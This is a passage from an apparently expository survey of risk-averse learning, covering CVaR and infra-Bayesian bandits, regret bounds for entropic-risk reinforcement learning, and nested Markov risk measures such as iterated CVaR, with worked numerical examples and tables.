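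The dual formula allows the probability of the zero to be multiplied by up to ten, which raises it from 0.1 to as much as 1. The credal set of B thus contains every distribution on 0 and 1, so the hypothesis is only that B pays either 0 or 1. The most a learner can guarantee under this hypothesis is 0.5 per round, by pulling A, so the infra-Bayesian target is the same as the CVaR target. But the rewards compared with this target are the ones B actually pays. If B pays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, a learner that keeps pulling B ends up about 0.4 per round above the target.

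### A budget for trying the risky arm

Always pulling B is still a bad policy under this hypothesis, because nature may also make B pay 0 every time. The learner can instead start with B and switch to A for good if its total reward ever falls 2 behind what A would have paid. Its regret is then at most 2, whatever nature does. If B does pay 1 with probability 0.9, the learner's lead over A tends to grow, and the chance that it ever falls 2 behind is (1/9)⁴, or 1 in 6,561.

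The table compares three policies over 10,000 rounds. The loose hypothesis is the credal set from the dual formula. The sharp hypothesis is that arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability exactly 0.9, and the CVaR regret uses the same distribution.

| Policy | CVaR regret | Regret, loose hypothesis | Regret, sharp hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Always B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
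| B with a budget of 2 | about 5,000 | 2 | less than 1 |

Always pulling A has no regret under the loose hypothesis, so a learner that considers only this hypothesis has a regret bound that permits it to keep pulling B but doesn't require it to. Once the class also contains the sharp hypothesis, a learner must keep pulling B to have low regret under both hypotheses, and the learner with a budget achieves this low regret. No learner can also have low CVaR regret, because CVaR regret grows by 0.5 with every pull of B and regret under the sharp hypothesis grows by 0.4 with every pull of A.

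### Known and unknown probabilities

The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) explains that economists speak of decisions under risk when the probabilities are given and under uncertainty when they are not. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for betting on the Ellsberg urn whose proportions are known, whichever color wins. The CVaR learner is averse to risk. It penalizes the chance that B yields nothing, and more pulls only confirm that this chance is 0.1. The infra-Bayesian learner is averse to ambiguity, so it is cautious about B because it does not know which law B follows. Observations can help it learn that law.

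They help only if the learner considers suitable hypotheses. Suppose somebody draws 1,000 balls from Ellsberg's urn II, putting each one back, and 550 are red. The proportion of red is very likely between 0.52 and 0.58, so a $100 bet on red is worth at least $52 or so, more than the same bet on urn I. But this inference assumes that the urn's contents stay the same. If somebody may refill the urn before each draw, the 550 red balls don't guarantee any minimum chance of red on the next draw. Similarly, the loose hypothesis remains true however often B has paid, so the learner with a budget keeps its budget in case the payments stop.

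Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can both make sense for the same machine. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that has to move objects and clean among people. Fixed probability distributions describe its own movements and the objects fairly well, but people's behavior is known only up to a set of distributions and may change in response to the robot's earlier actions. More data on a slippery glass improves the estimate of how often the robot drops it, but cannot determine how strongly the robot should avoid dropping it.

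### Should a belief describe the world or the caution?

Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present the theory as a way to learn some properties of an environment that is too complex to model exactly, for example that every other bit in a stream is 0. (Diffractor is Alex Appel's forum name.)

Rohin Shah summarized the sequence in his Alignment Newsletter after Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about it on a podcast. He was impressed, but thought nothing forced the theory to use the worst case, and that the best case would probably give the same results with suitable changes. Risk aversion did not seem to him enough to justify using the worst case, because people's risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning and none of the results depended on risk aversion.

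Kosoy replied that reasoning from the worst case makes guarantees possible. If the true environment satisfies some hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent eventually gets at least the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. Under the loose hypothesis, for example, the best case for arm B is a reward of 1 in every round, so an agent that goes by the best case pulls B. If B only ever gives 0, the hypothesis is still true and the best case is still 1, so the agent could keep pulling B and lose 0.5 per round forever.

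A remote worst case doesn't have to determine an infra-Bayesian agent's choice. A disaster that is equally bad whatever the agent does, such as a stroke in the next few seconds, lowers the value of every action equally and so doesn't affect the choice. The agent can also have an ordinary prior over hypotheses, including very loose ones. If it gives the sharp hypothesis about B a probability of 0.95 and the loose one 0.05, B is worth 0.95 · 0.9 = 0.855. The loose hypothesis would need a probability above 4/9 to make A the better choice.

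Kosoy also pointed out that worst-case reasoning and risk aversion may not be so different, since by duality an infradistribution is a concave functional of the reward. Shah objected that a belief should "reflect reality", which is different from rationalizing someone's caution. He imagined a sequence of bits in which a fair coin produces every even bit and another agent chooses every odd bit. You cannot model the agent exactly, but you suspect it chooses 1 slightly more often. A risk-averse person might make a small bet that an odd bit will be 1. Someone who represents the agent's choices as entirely unknown would never bet on them. Shah asked whether it would mean anything to use duality to turn the risk-averse person's functional into a set of distributions.

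One reply was that this always works, so one can interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about some part of the environment. Its recommendation for the odd bits was to consider several hypotheses, only some of which leave those bits unspecified. The agent would then probably bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing, much like the learner with a budget.

The duality is correct for monotone criteria, but it concerns the value of a single decision. B's actual law always belongs to the credal set in the dual formula, so the loose hypothesis is true, but it leaves out nearly everything a CVaR learner knows about B after a few thousand pulls. When the infra-Bayesian learner also gets the sharp hypothesis, it loses its reason to avoid B, whereas the CVaR learner avoids B even though it knows B's law. One could imitate the CVaR learner by deliberately keeping sharp hypotheses out of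 the class, but the regret bound would still only permit the learner to avoid B, not require it.

### Betting half the money

Kosoy gave an example of an infradistribution that recommends a moderate bet. Suppose an agent has half a dollar, can bet any part of it on a bit at even odds, and values money linearly. If its belief is a credal set, it should bet everything or nothing, because the worst-case value changes in proportion to the amount bet. If the probability of a 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.7, each dollar bet on 1 loses 10 cents on average in the worst case, and each dollar bet on 0 loses 40 cents, so the agent should not bet. If the lower limit is 0.55 instead, each dollar bet on 1 gains at least 10 cents on average, so the agent should bet all it has.

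Kosoy's infradistribution consists of the mixtures of two measures. The first, 3δ₀, gives the outcome 0 a weight of 3, and the second, δ₁, gives the outcome 1 a weight of 1. If the agent bets x on 1, it ends up with ½ − x after a 0 and ½ + x after a 1, so the value of the bet is

min { 3(½ − x), ½ + x }.

The value is ½ with no bet and 0 with a bet of the whole half dollar. The best bet is x = ¼, where the two terms are equal and the value is ¾.

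The weights of 3 and 1 are not probabilities. Kosoy suggested comparing the guarantees of different hypotheses. A crisp hypothesis guarantees a specific expected reward if the true distribution is in its set and guarantees nothing otherwise. A non-crisp hypothesis guarantees an amount that depends on the true distribution, so one can think of the hypothesis as a fuzzy property of the distribution.

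We can work this out for the bet. A mixture of the two measures that makes a 1 come up with probability q has a total weight of 3/(1 + 2q). A value of ¾ therefore guarantees the agent an expected wealth of at least

¾ · (1 + 2q)/3 = (1 + 2q)/4.

This is 75 cents if a 1 is certain, 50 cents if the bit is a fair coin, and 25 cents if a 0 is certain. The factor (1 + 2q)/3 acts as the degree to which the distribution has the property, and ranges from 1/3 when a 0 is certain to 1 when a 1 is certain.

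So a non-crisp hypothesis can be about reality, but Shah's question of what determines the weights remains. A gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, and thinks that a 1 has probability ¾, also bets half her money at even odds. She has a definite probability and dislikes risk, while Kosoy's agent has no definite probability and values money linearly. This bet alone doesn't distinguish them, but if both learned that the probability is ¾, she would still bet half and the agent would bet everything. Shah concluded that he and Kosoy agreed on the mathematics and that he was confused about its philosophical implications.

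### Bayesian learners that dislike both

A learner can have a prior over possible laws and still be averse to risk. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, study such a learner in MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. It maximizes the CVaR of its total reward, taken over both the draw of the MDP from the prior and the randomness within the MDP. They show that the best policy is averse to both sources of uncertainty. They rewrite the problem as a two-player game and solve it approximately with tree search. This method clearly outperformed the alternatives in their experiments.

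The CVaR of the total treats the two sources differently. Suppose the learner pulls B ten times. In one version, each pull independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. In the other, there is a 0.9 probability that every pull gives 1, and otherwise every pull gives 0. In both versions, a single pull gives 1 with probability 0.9.

| What is uncertain | Mean of the total | CVaR of the total, α = 0.1 |
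|---|---|---|
| Each pull | 9 | 7.15 |
| The law of B | 9 | 0 |

Always pulling A gives 5. Bad luck in individual pulls partly averages out over ten pulls, but a bad law affects all ten. In the second version, the learner can do better than 0 by switching to A after the first zero. This strategy gives 10 if the law is good and 4.5 if it is bad, so its CVaR is 4.5, less than the 5 from always pulling A.

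The learner still always pulls A when the problem is extended to 10,000 pulls. Always pulling A has a CVaR of 5,000, while trying B once and switching to A if it pays 0 has a CVaR of 4,999.5. The learner therefore gives up a 90% chance of doubling its total to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. A learner with low infra-Bayesian regret could not always pull A if its class contained both laws, since doing so has a regret of 5,000 under the good law.

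*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two kinds of aversion. Its learner applies CVaR only to its beliefs about the transition probabilities and takes the ordinary mean over what happens once these are given. When the learner evaluates a policy with value function V, this changes each step of the calculation by

γ · CVaR_α[(p − P) · V],

where γ is the discount factor, P contains the true transition probabilities, and p is drawn from the learner's current beliefs. As the learner sees more data, p gets closer to P, and the change shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

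For arm B, this means taking the mean reward under each possible law and then the CVaR over laws. Suppose the learner initially considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, and B pays 1 in nine pulls out of ten. At α = 0.1, the value of B develops as follows:

| Pulls of B | Value of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 |

With CVaR over single rewards, the value would be 0 throughout. After ten typical pulls, this learner already prefers B to A. But before the first pull it values B at only 0.05, so if it always picks the arm with the higher value, it never pulls B and never collects the data that would make it prefer B.

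## Entropic risk in episodic reinforcement learning

In an episodic MDP, a learner that is averse to risk in an episode's total reward must consider at every step how much the later rewards could vary. Ronald Howard and James Matheson proposed entropic risk as an objective for MDPs in 1972. For decades, most work on their formulation assumed that the agent knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator. The first regret bounds for an agent with neither appeared in 2020.

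### The Bellman equation

Let r_h be the reward at step h, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state and the action. The entropic value of a policy from state s at step h is

V_h(s) = −(1/β)·ln E[exp(−β(r_h + … + r_H))].

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the factor exp(−βr_h) comes out of the expectation. Given the next state s′, the expectation of the remaining factors is exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′)). Averaging over s′ gives the Bellman equation, a formula for the value at one step in terms of the values at the next:

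V_h(s) = r_h − (1/β)·ln Σ P_h(s′ | s, a)·exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′)),

where the sum runs over s′ and a is the policy's action. The last part is the entropic risk of the next state's value. Applying the functional once to the total reward therefore gives the same number as applying it at every step, so the static and nested objectives coincide.

Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 in the first step. If it pays, it pays again with probability 0.9 in the second step. If it doesn't, it is damaged and pays with probability 0.5.

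| Functional | Applied to the total | Applied at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.555 | 1.555 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Working backwards from the last step and picking the action with the highest value in each state gives the best policy. This takes about as much computation as maximizing the mean. The policy depends only on the current state and the step number. Rewards collected earlier in the episode add the same amount to the value of every continuation, so they do not affect which one is best.

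The best action also doesn't depend on what could have happened elsewhere in the episode. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, trace this to the independence property: if one reward distribution has a higher entropic value than another, it still does after both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportions. CVaR lacks this property. At α = 0.2, a sure reward of 0.6 is better than a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which has a CVaR of 0.5. But if the decision comes up only half the time and the reward is 1 the other half, the risky option is better, with a CVaR of 0.75 against 0.6. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, credit Marthe and co-authors with proving that, among risk measures based on a utility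 function, only the entropic family satisfies such a step-by-step recursion.

### Regret and the first algorithms

As with the mean, the regret after M episodes is the sum of the gaps between the value of the best policy and the value of the learner's policy, but both values are entropic. The regret does not include a penalty for the spread between episodes. The starting states may be arbitrary, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

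Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved the first regret bounds in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an entropic value lies between 0 and H for every β. Even a learner that learns nothing therefore has regret of at most MH, so an exponential factor in a regret bound cannot come from the scale of the values.

Their first algorithm, RSVI, is a form of value iteration. Before each episode it goes through the steps from last to first and does the following for every state and action it has tried:

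1. It averages exp(−β(r_h + V_{h+1}(s′))) over the next states s′ it has observed.
2. It subtracts a bonus proportional to (1 − e^{−βH})·√(S/n), where n is the number of observations. The result may not fall below the value that corresponds to the maximum reward in every remaining step.
3. It takes the logarithm and divides by −β to get an estimated value.

The learner then plays the action with the highest estimate in each state. The algorithm subtracts the bonus because a smaller exponential means a higher value. Like CVaR-UCB, it thus combines optimism about unknown quantities with aversion to known risks. The second algorithm, RSQ, updates a running average after each step instead of storing past observations.

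Up to logarithms, the regret bound for RSVI, in the form in which Liang and Luo state it, is

e^{βH²}·(e^{βH} − 1)/β · HS√(AM).

The bound for RSQ has √S instead of S, an extra factor of √H and a similar exponential factor. With β = 1 and H = 5, the exponential factor e^{βH²}·(e^{βH} − 1) is already about 10¹³.

### The exponential Bellman equation

*Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that the factor e^{βH²} came from the analysis. The learner samples next states from the true distribution P, but the entropic value weights them by the worst-case distribution Q from the dual formula. Q can give bad next states up to e^{βH} times as much weight as P does. The 2020 proof allowed for this ratio separately at each of the H steps, and the product of these H factors is e^{βH²}.

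Over a whole episode, however, the ratio of Q to P cannot exceed e^{βH}. For a sequence of states with total reward R, the ratio is exp(−βR)/E[exp(−βR)], and R is between 0 and H. A bad next state can have a large ratio only if much of the possible reward is still to come, so the ratio can't be large at every step.

The improved proof keeps track of W_h = exp(−βV_h) instead of V_h. Taking exponentials on both sides of the Bellman equation gives

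W_h(s) = exp(−βr_h)·Σ P_h(s′ | s, a)·W_{h+1}(s′).

There is no logarithm left, and an error in W_{h+1} carries over to W_h multiplied by exp(−βr_h), which is at most 1. The proof takes a logarithm only once, at the end, to convert W₁ back to V₁. Since W₁ can be as small as e^{−βH}, this step can multiply a small error by up to e^{βH}/β.

The new algorithms, RSVI2 and RSQ2, also use a smaller bonus in later steps, because less reward remains to be earned. For a risk-averse learner, the change is minor. With β = 1 and H = 20, the factor in front of the square root in the bonus falls from almost 1 in the first step to 0.63 in the last. For a risk-seeking learner, who uses exp(βR) instead of exp(−βR), it falls from about 485 million to 1.7. The regret bound for RSVI2 is the earlier bound without the factor e^{βH²}.

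### Keeping the whole distribution

Liang and Luo obtain the same bound with algorithms that estimate the distribution of the total reward instead of a single value. Like CVaR-UCB, RODI-MF makes the estimated distribution optimistic by moving its worst part to the highest possible reward. But the number of possible totals can grow like S^H, so with 10 states and 20 steps the algorithm might have to store 10²⁰ numbers.

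RODI-MB avoids this by being optimistic about the transition probabilities: of those close to the observed frequencies, it uses the ones that give the highest entropic value. Liang and Luo prove that RODI-MB always chooses the same policy as ROVI, an algorithm that stores only the exponentials W_h. A learner with an entropic objective therefore does not need the full distribution, though it is useful for the proof.

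### A rare bad episode

These bounds still grow exponentially with H, and Fei and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is unavoidable. Their example for a risk-averse learner has one decision per episode. After it, the episode pays either 1 in each of the following H steps or nothing at all. The worse of two actions leads to an episode without reward with probability e^{−βH}, and the better one with a slightly lower probability. For the worse action and β = 1:

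| | H = 5 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an episode without reward | 1 in 148 | 1 in 485 million |
| Mean total reward | 4.97 | 20.00 |
| Entropic value | 4.31 | 19.31 |

With H = 20, the bad episodes lower the mean by 0.00000004 and the entropic value by 0.69. Under the worst-case distribution Q, about half of all episodes are bad. The learner has to estimate how often bad episodes occur, but it will probably see none in a hundred million episodes.

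A rough calculation gives the regret. Suppose the two probabilities differ by d. The entropic values then differ by about g = d·e^{βH}/(2β). Telling the actions apart takes about e^{−βH}/d² episodes, which equals e^{βH}/(4β²g²). Each episode with the worse action adds g to the regret, so exploring adds about e^{βH}/(4β²g), while failing to explore adds up to gM. The two amounts are equal at

e^{βH/2}·√M / (2β).

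This requires M to be at least about e^{βH}, because otherwise the calculation calls for a larger gap than the example allows.

In 2020, Fei and colleagues published a lower bound of (e^{βH/2} − 1)/β·√(T·ln T), where T = MH is the total number of steps. Liang and Luo found a mistake in the last line of the proof and showed that the proof only supports the bound with M in place of T. They also proved a lower bound that grows with the numbers of states and actions, but only for risk-seeking learners, for whom the rare event is a large reward.

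Their example resembles a bandit with many arms. The learner can wait in the first state before it enters a tree of choices. At the end of each branch, one more action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends or to one that gives no reward. Only one combination of waiting time, branch and final action has a slightly higher chance of reaching the rewarding state. The number of combinations is proportional to H·S·A, and the learner has to try enough of them to find the best one.

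### Closing the gap

RSVI2's bound has a factor of e^{βH}, while the rough calculation gives e^{βH/2}. This gap has the same cause as the one between 1/α and 1/√α for the CVaR bandit. RSVI2's bonus depends on the range of the exponentials but not on how rarely they are large. In the example, exp(−βR) is close to 0 in nearly every episode, so its variance is tiny, but the bonus shrinks no faster than if exp(−βR) were 0 or 1 with equal probability.

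Essakine and Vernade use a bonus based on the estimated variance. Let G be the largest total reward that any episode can have, which is at most H. Their regret bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

(e^{βG/2} − e^{−βG/2})/β · √(HSAM) + e^{βH}/β · S²AH.

They also sketch a lower bound that matches the first term. As β approaches 0, the first term becomes G√(HSAM), the best possible rate for the ordinary mean. The second term does not grow with M, apart from logarithmic factors.

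Their proof depends on the variance of exp(−βR) divided by the square of its mean. They show that this ratio equals the χ²-divergence between Q and P, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. When rewards range from 0 to G, the ratio can be as large as (e^{βG} − 1)²/(4e^{βG}), which is about 37 for βG = 5 and 121 million for βG = 20. The variance of R plays this role in the ordinary problem. The learner's data always come from P, and the exponential factor reflects how poorly those samples represent Q.

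The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and all logarithms except ln M in the lower bound for two actions. The last two columns give the exponential factor for β = 1, with G = H. Essakine and Vernade also report a 2023 bound by Hu and Leung.

| Result | Regret | H = 5 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSVI | e^{βH²}·(e^{βH} − 1)/β · HS√(AM) | 10¹³ | 2.5·10¹⁸² |
| RSVI2, RODI-MF, RODI-MB | (e^{βH} − 1)/β · HS√(AM) | 147 | 4.9·10⁸ |
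| Hu and Leung | (e^{βH} − 1)/β · H√(SAM) | 147 | 4.9·10⁸ |
| Essakine and Vernade, first term | (e^{βG/2} − e^{−βG/2})/β · √(HSAM) | 12.1 | 22,026 |
| Lower bound, two actions | (e^{βH/2} − 1)/β · √(M·ln M) | 11.2 | 22,025 |
| Lower bound, risk-seeking | (e^{βH/6} − 1)/β · √(HSAM) | 1.3 | 27 |

A regret bound is informative only once it falls below the trivial bound MH. For 10 states, 2 actions and H = 5, this takes about 4.3 million episodes with the RSVI2 bound and about 34,000 with the bound of Essakine and Vernade, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For H = 20, it takes about 5·10¹⁹ and 100 billion episodes, respectively.

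The second term of Essakine and Vernade's bound accounts for most of the 34,000 and the 100 billion. It also limits the benefit of using G. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a game with 100 moves, then G = 1 and the exponential in the first term is close to 1 for β = 1. But the second term still contains e¹⁰⁰, because Essakine and Vernade bound it loosely by assuming that every step could give a reward of 1. In their experiments on an MDP with eight states, their algorithm had lower regret than earlier ones, and its advantage grew with β.

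### How much risk aversion is reasonable?

For long episodes, β = 1 makes the learner extremely risk-averse. Suppose an episode pays 20 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. With β = 1, the episode's entropic value is 4.6, so the learner would prefer a guaranteed 5. With β = 0.05, the value is 19.66, slightly below the mean of 19.8.

Liang and Luo recommend a β of order 1/H. The variance of the total reward can be of order H², so the penalty of β/2 times the variance is then at most of the same order as the mean. For such a β, the factor (e^{βH} − 1)/β is of order H instead of growing exponentially. With H = 20, the factor is 34 for β = 0.05 and 485 million for β = 1. Avoiding exponential growth in the RSVI bound would require a β of order 1/H², which Fei and colleagues rejected in 2021 because it leaves almost no risk aversion.

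### With a simulator, discounting or many states

The exponential is not caused by the difficulty of reaching particular states. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied a learner with a simulator that can request a sample of the next state for any state and action. It wants to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Their setting has no episodes. Instead, a discount factor γ makes each reward count γ times as much as one a step earlier, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. According to Essakine and Vernade, the learner needs at least about

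SA·e^{β/(1−γ)} / (β²ε²)

samples, while the algorithms of Mortensen and Talebi needed a number that grows like e^{2β/(1−γ)}. With γ = 0.95, the two exponentials are 485 million and 2·10¹⁷.

Essakine and Vernade closed the corresponding gap in the episodic setting without a simulator. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, keeps an upper bound on how far its current policy is from the best one and stops when this bound is small enough. For small ε, it needs about SAH·e^{βG}/(β²ε²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. In the discounted setting with a simulator, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the extra exponential factor for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ).

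"Recursive" in these titles means nested, a distinction that matters again once there is discounting. For entropic risk ρ_β with parameter β,

ρ_β(γX) = γ·ρ_{γβ}(X).

Applying the functional once to the discounted total makes the learner's effective risk parameter fall from β to γβ, γ²β and so on at successive steps, so the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed. The recursive objective uses the same β at every step, so the best action depends only on the state. The static and nested values are therefore equal for plain sums of rewards but not for discounted ones.

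Bounds that contain S are of little use when there are very many states. A paper by Fei, Yang and Wang extended the 2020 results to learners that approximate values with linear or more general functions. The later *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) considers several learners at once, and its regret bound for entropic risk still has an exponential factor. If a value V is known only to lie between 0 and B, e^{βV} can be anything from 1 to e^{βB}, and avoiding the factor would take further assumptions about the distribution.

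## Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures

For CVaR and most other risk functionals, though not entropic risk, applying the functional at every step gives a different value than applying it once to an episode's total reward. In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński of Rutgers University developed a general theory of the step-by-step version, in which the agent applies a risk functional to the value of the next state at every transition. He called the resulting objectives Markov risk measures.

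### One functional per transition

The main reason for nesting is time consistency. Suppose two plans give the same reward now, and the first is worth at least as much as the second from then on, whatever happens next. A time-consistent agent then values the first plan at least as highly today. An agent that applies CVaR to the total reward can violate this. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a risky reward, its preference reversed once the decision arrived.

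Ruszczyński proved that time consistency leaves only one form, provided that the functionals are monotone and cash-additive and give zero reward a value of zero. As Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate the result, the value of the rewards from step h onward must be

r_h + ρ_h( r_{h+1} + ρ_{h+1}( r_{h+2} + … + ρ_{H−1}(r_H) … )),

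where each ρ_h is a one-step functional. The Markov part of the definition is that the agent's attitude to the next transition may depend on the past only through the current state. The best policy then satisfies the dynamic programming equation

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + ρ(V_{h+1}(s′)) },

where s′ is drawn from the transition probabilities P_h(· | s, a). This is the ordinary Bellman equation with ρ in place of the expectation, and the best action depends only on the state and the step number.

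If the process never ends and a discount factor γ < 1 applies, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ·ρ(V(s′)) }.

The best policy is then stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step, as long as rewards are bounded and the rewards, transition probabilities and functional do not change over time. To see why, suppose two candidate value functions differ by at most d in every state. Because ρ is monotone and cash-additive, their values under ρ also differ by at most d, so the right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Repeating the calculation shrinks any initial error by a factor of γ each time, so all starting points lead to the same V. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), by Bäuerle and Glauner, proves that stationary optimal policies exist for a broad class of functionals with this contraction property.

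### A robust MDP

If ρ is coherent, we can replace it with its dual formula:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + min over Q in C(P_h(· | s, a)) of E_Q[V_{h+1}(s′)] }.

This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP, in which nature picks each transition distribution from a credal set around the reference model P. For CVaR, nature can again make each next state at most 1/α times as likely as under P.

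Nature chooses separately for each state, action and step, and no choice restricts any other. Researchers on robust MDPs call sets with this property rectangular. This property makes the step-by-step calculation valid, but it also lets nature combine bad conditions that could not occur together. Suppose one road floods in rain and another closes in extreme heat, and the set for each road describes uncertainty about today's weather. When the agent compares the roads, it assumes rain on the first and heat on the second.

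Independence also allows bad outcomes to accumulate over time. Suppose an episode consists of two independent draws, each paying 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and let α = 0.1.

| CVaR, α = 0.1 | Highest probability of two zeros | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Of the total | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nested | 1 | 0 |

Under P, both draws are zero with probability 0.01. For the CVaR of the total, nature can raise this probability tenfold to 0.1, and it puts the remaining 0.9 on a total of 1. For the nested CVaR, nature can make a zero ten times as likely in each draw, so both zeros become certain.

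Without discounting, the nested value can be −∞. Suppose a process gives a reward of −1 per step and stops with probability 0.1 after each step. It lasts ten steps on average, and the longest fifth of runs average about 25. But at α = 0.2, nature can raise the probability of continuing from 0.9 to 1 at every step, so the process never stops. The nested value is finite only if α is above 0.9. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) therefore requires the system to be "risk-transient", which means roughly that it still stops soon enough for the value to be finite under the worst probabilities nature can choose.

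The nested value can also be higher than the CVaR of the total. Suppose that half of all episodes pay 0.4 for sure, and the other half pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is 0.36, but the nested value is 0.4. To reach 0.36, nature has to double the overall probability of a zero from 0.05 to 0.1 and make all other episodes pay 0.4. A zero would then be certain within the risky half, ten times as likely as under P, but the nested objective lets nature at most double its probability at that step.

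### Two treatments

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the choice between the objectives with two medical treatments and α = 0.05. In terms of rewards, death scores 0, some improvement 0.5, great improvement 0.6 and a full cure 1. Each treatment has two stages:

- With treatment 1, 5% of patients do badly in the first stage. Of these, 5% die and the others improve greatly. Of the remaining patients, 5% improve greatly and 95% are cured.
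- With treatment 2, 1% do badly in the first stage. Of these, 1% die and the others improve somewhat. Of the remaining patients, 1% improve somewhat and 99% are cured.

| | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Treatment 1 has a nested value of 0 because the bad event has a probability of exactly 5% at both stages, so nature can make it certain at each. Both the nested objective and the CVaR of the total favor treatment 2. Du and colleagues conclude that the CVaR of the total favors treatment 1 because of an arithmetic error. They treat the entire worst 5% of patients on treatment 2 as dead or only somewhat improved, although only 1.99% are.

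A small change does produce the intended disagreement. If treatment 2 also has side effects that lower every score by 0.3, both of its values fall to 0.5, so the CVaR of the total favors treatment 1 while the nested CVaR still favors treatment 2.

Du and colleagues also stress that the nested CVaR is not a CVaR of the total at a stricter level. With two random stages, nature can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α², so the nested value is at least the CVaR of the total at level α². For treatment 2 without side effects, that CVaR is 0.48 and the nested value is 0.8.

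### States that the learner rarely sees

Du and colleagues call the nested objective iterated CVaR and study it in episodic MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. Regret is the same sum over M episodes as before, but V is now the nested value of a policy. All transitions come from P.

Before each episode, their algorithm ICVaR-RM works backwards through the steps. For each state and action, it computes the CVaR of the next state's value under the observed frequencies and adds a bonus proportional to H/(α√n), where n is the number of times it has tried the action in that state. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

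min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^{H−1}) } · HS√(HAM)/α.

Here w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at any given step. The minimum measures how poorly the learner's data represent the episodes that determine the nested value. Nature can make a state at most 1/α times as likely per transition, so at most 1/α^{H−1} times as likely by the last step. It also cannot raise a probability above 1, which limits the increase to a factor of 1/w. With α = 0.2 and H = 10, the first limit contributes a factor of about 1,400 to the regret bound. If w is 1/1,000, the second limit reduces this factor to about 32.

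The proof of the lower bound shows why rare states matter. In an example with six states in a row and α = 0.2, the episode moves from each of the first five states to the next with probability 0.25, and otherwise enters a state that pays a fixed reward at every remaining step. The learner's choice matters only in the sixth state, where the actions differ slightly in their probability of leading to a low fixed reward. The learner reaches that state in one of 1,024 episodes on average.

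Moving along the row is always the worst outcome, and its probability is above α, so nature can make it certain. The nested value therefore depends only on the decision in the sixth state. Choosing the wrong action there reduces the nested value by 5,120 times as much as it reduces the average reward per episode, with a factor of 1,024 from the row and a factor of 5 from the final transition.

On such an instance, every learner has regret of order at least H√(AM/(αw)). On another instance, where w is smaller than α^{H−1}, the lower bound is √(AM/α^{H−1}). So both parts of the minimum are necessary, and for a fixed α regret can grow exponentially with episode length.

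### The worst path

As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the lowest possible value, and the learner maximizes the smallest total reward that an episode can have. Du and colleagues call this Worst Path RL. Their bounds for iterated CVaR become infinite in this limit, but the problem gets easier, because the learner only has to know which next states are possible, not how probable they are.

Their algorithm, MaxWP, values each action by the worst next state observed so far and picks the action with the highest value. It needs no exploration bonus because its estimates can be wrong only by being too high, which happens when the learner has not yet seen a bad next state. An overestimated action gets more tries until that state turns up. The bandit algorithm MIN works the same way.

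The regret does not grow with M, but it does grow as the rarest transitions become rarer and the hardest states to reach become harder to reach. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 tries, the learner needs 1,000 tries on average to find out, and each can add as much as H to its regret. After that, the action adds no more regret. But the learner never knows when it has finished learning, because it can't distinguish an impossible disaster from one it hasn't seen yet. Du and colleagues leave open how to identify the best policy with a given level of confidence.

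### Recursive certainty equivalents

Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat several functionals at once. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a concave, nondecreasing function with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0. One can think of b as the part of an uncertain future income that a person spends today. What remains, X − b, is uncertain and counts only through u, which penalizes shortfalls more than it rewards surpluses.

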